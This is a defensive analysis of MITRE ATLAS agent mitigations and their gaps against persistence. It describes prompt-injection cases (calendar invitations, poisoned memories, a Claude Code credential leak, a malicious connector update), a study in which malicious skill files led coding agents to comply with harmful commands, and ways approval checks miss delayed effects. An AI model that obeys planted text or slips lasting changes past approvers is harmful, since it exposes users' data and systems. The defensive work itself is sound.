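Six mitigations in ATLAS deal with permissions, approval and isolation. Three limit permissions, one for privileged agents, one for agents that represent one user, and one for tools that several agents share. The fourth requires a person to approve actions, and the fifth restricts tool calls once untrusted data has entered the model's input. The sixth, segmentation, puts sandboxes and other boundaries between an agent's components.

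MITRE's release 2026.07 has 32 links between these six mitigations and techniques. The table groups the links by tactic and shows how many of each tactic's techniques have at least one link.

| Tactic | Techniques with a link | Links | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Collection | Data from AI Services and its two sub-techniques | 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 6 | 1 of 6 |
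| Execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement | AI Agent Tool Invocation | 6 | 1 of 6, 1 of 4 and 1 of 3 |
| Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Credential access | RAG Credential Harvesting; AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | 3 | 2 of 7 |
| Reconnaissance | Active Scanning | 1 | 1 of 8 |
| Persistence | None | 0 | 0 of 9 |

All six mitigations are linked to tool invocation and to exfiltration through tools. None is linked to any of the nine persistence techniques. None is linked to Escape to Host either, which is surprising because segmentation includes sandboxing. Two related measures, logging an agent's activity and validating the inputs and outputs of its tools, also aren't linked to persistence.

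Seven of the nine persistence techniques have mitigations other than permissions, such as memory hardening or checks on training data. The exceptions are AI Agent Tool Poisoning and leaving hostile text where an AI system will later read it. Escape to Host and Deploy AI Agent have no mitigations at all.

The number of links is a poor measure of how strong a defence is. MITRE typically writes that a defence "can limit" or "can prevent" something, without estimating how often. Three of the six links to exfiltration are also versions of the same advice to keep permissions narrow.

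These counts are for release 2026.07, which includes changes dated 31 July, so a company should repeat them on the release it uses. The links will matter more if software starts to rely on them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre connected with MITRE, plans to use an ATLAS "knowledge graph" as the source for an AI agent that answers questions about the catalogue. If the graph has the same gaps, the agent may not mention permissions when a defender asks about persistence.

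### Why a missing link is weak evidence

A defence can work even if the catalogue records no link for it. For example, an office assistant without write access to its own settings can't change them.

MITRE accepts this reasoning elsewhere in ATLAS. Another mitigation restricts access to stored models and data, and MITRE links it to two persistence techniques (manipulating a model and poisoning training data) because access controls can prevent tampering. Access controls can protect a settings file in the same way. Even red teaming, MITRE's only mitigation for changes to an agent's configuration, is partly meant to improve access controls. The missing link therefore looks like an oversight rather than a deliberate choice.

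Timing may explain some of the gaps. MITRE last revised five of the six mitigations in December 2025, before it added Escape to Host in January 2026 and AI Agent Tool Poisoning in March. But the entries on context poisoning and configuration changes date from September 2025, so timing can't explain those gaps.

ATT&CK treats permissions as a defence against persistence. Four of its five mitigations for scheduled tasks concern permissions in some way. MITRE recommends letting only authorised administrators create tasks on remote systems, letting only administrators raise a task's priority, restricting access to the relevant files and folders, and running tasks under the user's own account. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1053.005 Scheduled Task*, part of a mapping between security controls and ATT&CK, also lists controls on privileged access and standard system configurations as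 mitigations for this technique.

ATT&CK also has an Escape to Host entry, whose mitigations include limiting container privileges, isolating containers more strictly and keeping software up to date. ATLAS lists none of these mitigations for the technique.

MITRE's *Privileged Account Management (M1026)* recommends asking for the user's password each time someone runs a command with higher permissions, which is similar to requiring approval for every tool call. This keeps an intruder who gets into an open session from automatically using those permissions. An agent working in an open session poses the same problem.

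The comparison with ATT&CK has limits, though. Ordinary employees rarely need to create tasks on other people's machines, so a company can forbid it with little disruption. But an office assistant creates tasks because its user wants it to. Restricting who may use the scheduler doesn't help much when the assistant is an authorised user.

The nine persistence techniques in ATLAS therefore need to be judged separately. Narrow write access would plausibly limit changes to an agent's settings, a model, training data or a searchable database, if the change had to go through the agent's account. It would do much less against poisoned memories, because the assistant is supposed to save memories. It would not stop outsiders from planting hostile text on a website or in a data source, since they don't need the agent's permissions to do so. Requiring approval for outgoing messages could slow a self-replicating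 prompt, and a list of approved tools could keep out some malicious ones.

Isolation also helps more than its missing link suggests, but only for the tools it contains, so knowing that an agent has a sandbox is not enough to judge how well it is protected. A case study in MITRE's file covers the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub's automated workflows. Shell commands ran in a sandbox without access to the workflow's credentials, but the tool for reading files ran outside it. Microsoft's researchers showed that hostile text could get the agent to reveal a credential through the file-reading tool. They reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

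### How agents behave when every action is approved in advance

Links are expert judgements about what might help. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements by ATT&CK tactic, but of the agents rather than the permissions around them.

A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Developers often download skills from public collections or copy them from coworkers. Yang and colleagues took 471 harmful Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of security tests, and had six language models each describe every command as a routine setup step. This produced 2,826 skill files.

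They then gave two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, the harmless task of building a simple web app in a folder containing one of the files. Each agent had 120 seconds, and the software approved every action automatically. The results therefore show how often a model follows a harmful instruction when no permission check can block it.

The measure is the exploitability rate:

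exploitability rate = runs labelled as exploited ÷ completed runs

Yang and colleagues completed 5,629 runs and counted a run as exploited if the agent declared that it would run the harmful command or confirmed that it had. Gemini CLI was exploited in about 96 percent of its runs and Qwen Code in 72 to 74 percent, depending on how the team resolved disagreements between the judges.

| Tactic | Exploited runs | Rate for both agents | 95% interval | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
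|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Privilege escalation | 807 of 932 | 86.6% | 84.2–88.6% | 95.5% | 77.7% |
| Persistence | 74 of 96 | 77.1% | 67.7–84.4% | 93.8% | 60.4% |
| Exfiltration | 88 of 131 | 67.2% | 58.7–74.6% | 95.5% | 38.5% |

The agents differed greatly, which the combined rates don't show. Gemini CLI complied at about the same rate for all three tactics. Qwen Code complied with exfiltration much less often than with privilege escalation, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated commands involving outside servers as largely irrelevant to a local coding job. Setup commands that change only the local machine look more like ordinary work. If other agents share Qwen Code's pattern, models are least likely to comply with the actions that permission schemes already cover best, and more likely to make inconspicuous local changes that may last.

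The ranking is unreliable, however. The intervals for persistence and exfiltration overlap considerably. Each command produced up to 12 runs, one for every combination of six descriptions and two agents, so the 96 persistence runs cover only about eight commands. Runs of the same command are likely to have similar results, so the persistence interval understates the uncertainty.

The study also counts each command under only one tactic, while ATT&CK lists some techniques, such as scheduled tasks, under several. Some commands with lasting effects may therefore be counted under privilege escalation, which is a much larger group. The 77.1 percent applies to a small set of commands, not to persistence in general.

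Three language models judged the transcripts and decided by majority vote. For Qwen Code, they agreed no more than chance would predict, and their individual estimates ranged from 22 to 95 percent. A person who checked a sample without seeing the votes mostly agreed with the majority and put the overall rate for Qwen Code at about 71 percent. This makes the overall rate fairly credible, but the rates for single tactics have less support.

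The 77.1 percent figure also counts declared intentions, not damage. A separate check confirmed that the harmful command had executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the short time limit and the restrictive sandbox, which often stopped the agent before it could finish. They argue, reasonably, that the agent had already been persuaded, but the figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that would leave a lasting foothold.

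The agents rarely resisted because they spotted the danger, and they explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99 percent of all runs. When Qwen Code didn't comply, it usually didn't mention the setup step at all, and in about a tenth of these cases it dismissed the step as irrelevant. It might have complied more often on a task where the step seemed relevant.

The rates also assume that the agent has already loaded a malicious skill. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier survey that examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 (about 0.16 percent) as malicious. Malicious skills could make up a higher or lower share of downloads, since attackers imitate popular skills. Yang and colleagues also cite research that found critical security flaws, a broader category than deliberate attacks, in 13.4 percent of the skills in one registry.

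Yang and colleagues recommend human approval for high-risk actions such as shell commands, but they didn't test it. The obvious next step would be to repeat the runs with approval switched on, once with people and once with an automated reviewer. Comparing these results with those from the original runs would measure how much the permission scheme contributes.

### Why acceptance rates don't show what approvers miss

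Approvers can make two kinds of mistake. They can block a safe action, which is a false alarm, or approve an unsafe one, which is a miss. The share of requests they approve depends on both:

share approved = (1 − *u*) × (1 − *f*) + *u* × *m*

Here *u* is the share of requests that are unsafe, *f* is the false alarm rate and *m* is the miss rate. Suppose 1 percent of requests are unsafe and there are no false alarms. An approver who catches every unsafe request approves 99 percent of all requests, and one who approves everything approves 100 percent. Their miss rates are 0 and 100 percent, but their acceptance rates differ by only one percentage point.

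This makes a published acceptance rate hard to interpret. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own use of Codex, the automated reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99.0 percent. If seven requests were unsafe and the reviewer rejected those seven, it missed none. If 50 were unsafe, the same acceptance rate means it missed at least 43 of them, or 86 percent.

Measuring a miss rate requires a set of actions already known to be unsafe. OpenAI came closer to measuring one after the Hugging Face incident, when it found that the Codex reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. The miss rate in those runs could therefore be anywhere below 50 percent. Users should be tested the same way, because a high acceptance rate could reflect careful reading of mostly safe requests or a habit of clicking "yes".

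The share of harmful actions that get past both the model and the approver is the share the model lets through multiplied by the approver's miss rate. Suppose an approver misses 10 percent of harmful persistence actions. At the rates in the skill-file study, about 9.4 percent of attempts would get past both Gemini CLI and the approver, and about 6 percent past both Qwen Code and the approver. This assumes that the agent and the approver make mistakes independently. They may not, since a description that makes a harmful command look routine to the agent may also make it look routine to the approver.

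An automated reviewer also may not count as human approval. MITRE says that audit agents may assist, but that "final adjudication should be conducted by a human decision-maker". A company that uses a second model as its reviewer may have a useful defence, but it hasn't adopted the mitigation MITRE attaches those links to.

### Approval now, effect later

Most permission checks happen when the agent calls a tool. This works well for an email to a stranger, because the harm is immediate and the check can inspect the recipient and attachment. A saved memory or a scheduled task may have no effect until weeks later, when the agent has different data, tools or permissions.

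Suppose, for example, that an attacker plants a supplier preference in the assistant's saved notes. The approver sees a short, plausible note when the assistant saves it, and the later recommendation passes its check because it fits the user's saved preferences. Each decision looks fine on its own, and the problem is visible only if the second check includes the note's source.

Two case studies in MITRE's file involve delayed attacks. Researchers at SafeBreach, a security company, put instructions in a calendar invitation that Google's Gemini later read. The instructions took effect only when the user sent another, harmless message. Some of the actions, such as deleting calendar events, were tool calls, so a check when they were made could still have stopped them. Radware, another security company, showed that hostile text could change ChatGPT's memory so that ChatGPT kept collecting sensitive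 information in later conversations. Blocking one outgoing request would have left the altered memory in place.

A tool can also change after someone approves it. In the Postmark case, according to MITRE, the attacker first published working versions of the connector under Postmark's name, then released the malicious version after the connector had passed 1,000 downloads a week. A company that had carefully reviewed the original would have approved a harmless tool, and that approval would have covered the malicious version unless the update triggered a new review.

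Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper included the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. They also advised scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. An agent's memory makes complete mediation harder to apply, because the application may load a note into the model's input without any tool call to check.

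In its entry on guardrails, MITRE recommends human approval for "high-impact, irreversible, privileged, or externally visible actions". Saving a memory usually seems to be none of these, because it is a small change that anyone can undo, it needs no special permissions, and nobody outside the company sees it. Adding "lasting" to the list would cover memories and scheduled tasks.

Source labels, expiry dates and rechecks when a note is loaded avoid the timing problem, because none of them requires an approver to predict how a note will affect the agent later.

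### The office assistant's five tools

The verdicts below are for an assistant whose company has set it up sensibly but has added no special controls on lasting changes. The assistant uses each employee's own permissions. Rules require a person to approve attachments to outside addresses and any email to a new outside address. Code runs in a sandbox that has no network connection and starts fresh each time. Memories and schedules have no separate rule, as in the three coding agents' documented defaults.

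"Covered" means software enforces a limit on the tool's main misuse. "Partly covered" means it limits some of the misuse, and "uncovered" means the scheme has no check aimed at the misuse.

| Tool | Main concern | Verdict | What still gets through | Control that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a calendar | Collection | Covered | Hostile text in an invitation, which may affect other tools | Limits on other tools after the assistant reads a stranger's text |
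| Send email | Exfiltration | Partly covered | Confidential text in a message to an approved address | Labels that follow confidential data into the message |
| Save memories | Persistence | Uncovered | A false or hostile note that later sessions load | Source labels, quarantine for notes based on outside text, and expiry |
| Schedule tasks | Persistence | Partly covered | A task that keeps running after its purpose has ended | Approval of new tasks, with an expiry date and a list of live tasks |
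| Run code | Execution, and escape from the sandbox | Partly covered | A flaw in the sandbox software, or harmful code that someone later uses | Updates, a host with nothing valuable on it, and review of code before use |

The calendar is covered because the assistant uses each employee's own permissions rather than a central account. SafeBreach showed that hostile text in an invitation is a real danger, but the harm happens when the assistant acts in response, so the place to stop it is usually another tool.

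Permissions cover email better than any other tool that can do serious damage. An outsider who wants the customer list has to get it past a rule on attachments. Permissions are weakest when the assistant summarises a confidential plan in the body of a reply to a supplier it often writes to. A rule that compares addresses can't detect this leak because the supplier's address is familiar. Systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL and FIDES, are designed for this problem.

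Permissions cover scheduling better than memory because a scheduled task usually has to call a tool to affect anything outside its own output, and those calls are subject to the same rules as any others. A task that tries to send the customer list to a stranger at three in the morning still needs approval. A memory can do harm without any tool call, by changing the advice the assistant gives, which the user may then act on. However, the scheme doesn't limit how long a scheduled task continues.

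The conclusion about code holds only if the sandbox stays offline, starts fresh each time, and contains every tool that can reach the files. The Claude Code case did not meet the last condition.

A tool for editing shared documents would need its own row. The tool would be uncovered if one of those documents contained the assistant's standing instructions, but making those instructions read-only would fix this without any approval prompts.

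The verdicts don't rank the gaps by urgency, which depends on what the assistant knows and what people do with its answers. A poisoned preference about restaurants matters much less than one about where to send payments.

### What the missing controls would cost

MITRE acknowledges that the benefits of human approval may conflict with the burden of extra approvals. It suggests matching oversight to consequences, so that minor, repetitive tasks need very little, while the most consequential systems may need approval from several people in different organisations. This is sensible for emails and payments but works less well for memories, because saving a note looks like a minor, repetitive task even if the note later causes trouble.

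Lasting changes are probably much rarer than other calls. In an invented example, an assistant makes 200 tool calls on a busy day: 120 to read things, 40 to send email, 26 to run code, 12 to save memories and 2 to schedule tasks. Ten of the emails go outside the company, and four of those go to a new address or have an attachment. Three of the memories come from sessions where the assistant has read a stranger's text. The choice of rule therefore greatly affects how many calls are covered.

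| What needs a person's approval | Prompts a day |
|---|---:|
| Every tool call | 200 |
| All email, memories and new tasks | 54 |
| All outside email, memories saved after a stranger's text, and new tasks | 15 |
| Outside email to a new address or with an attachment, memories saved after a stranger's text, and new tasks | 9 |

The company in the example already asks for the four email approvals. Covering memories and schedules, the two tools with the weakest limits on persistence, adds only five more, for a total of nine. People are more likely to read nine prompts than 200.

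The application could also eliminate some of those five by quarantining the three doubtful memories (storing them without loading them) and showing them to the user in a weekly list. This reduces the daily prompts to six. However, a legitimate preference may then take up to a week to take effect, which will annoy a user who has just asked the assistant to remember something. Exempting notes in the user's own words would prevent most of these delays.

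Reviewing memories after they take effect is less safe. With five sessions a day and a weekly review, as many as 35 sessions could load a bad note before anyone saw it. If the only protection were automatic deletion after 90 days, the number could reach 450. Quarantine reduces that number to zero for the notes it catches, but the application must correctly record where each note came from.

Other controls require effort rather than attention. Offline sandboxes need occasional exceptions, and labels on data need policies. Permissions with expiry dates have to be renewed. If the assistant has 20 standing tasks and each lasts four weeks, the user has to renew about five a week. Tasks that only read public pages could last longer, which would reduce the number of renewals.

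Read-only settings, fixed recipients and fresh sandboxes should come first because they need no daily decisions from the user. Approval is better kept for cases where a person has information that the software lacks, such as whether the sales manager wanted a new supplier to have the price list.
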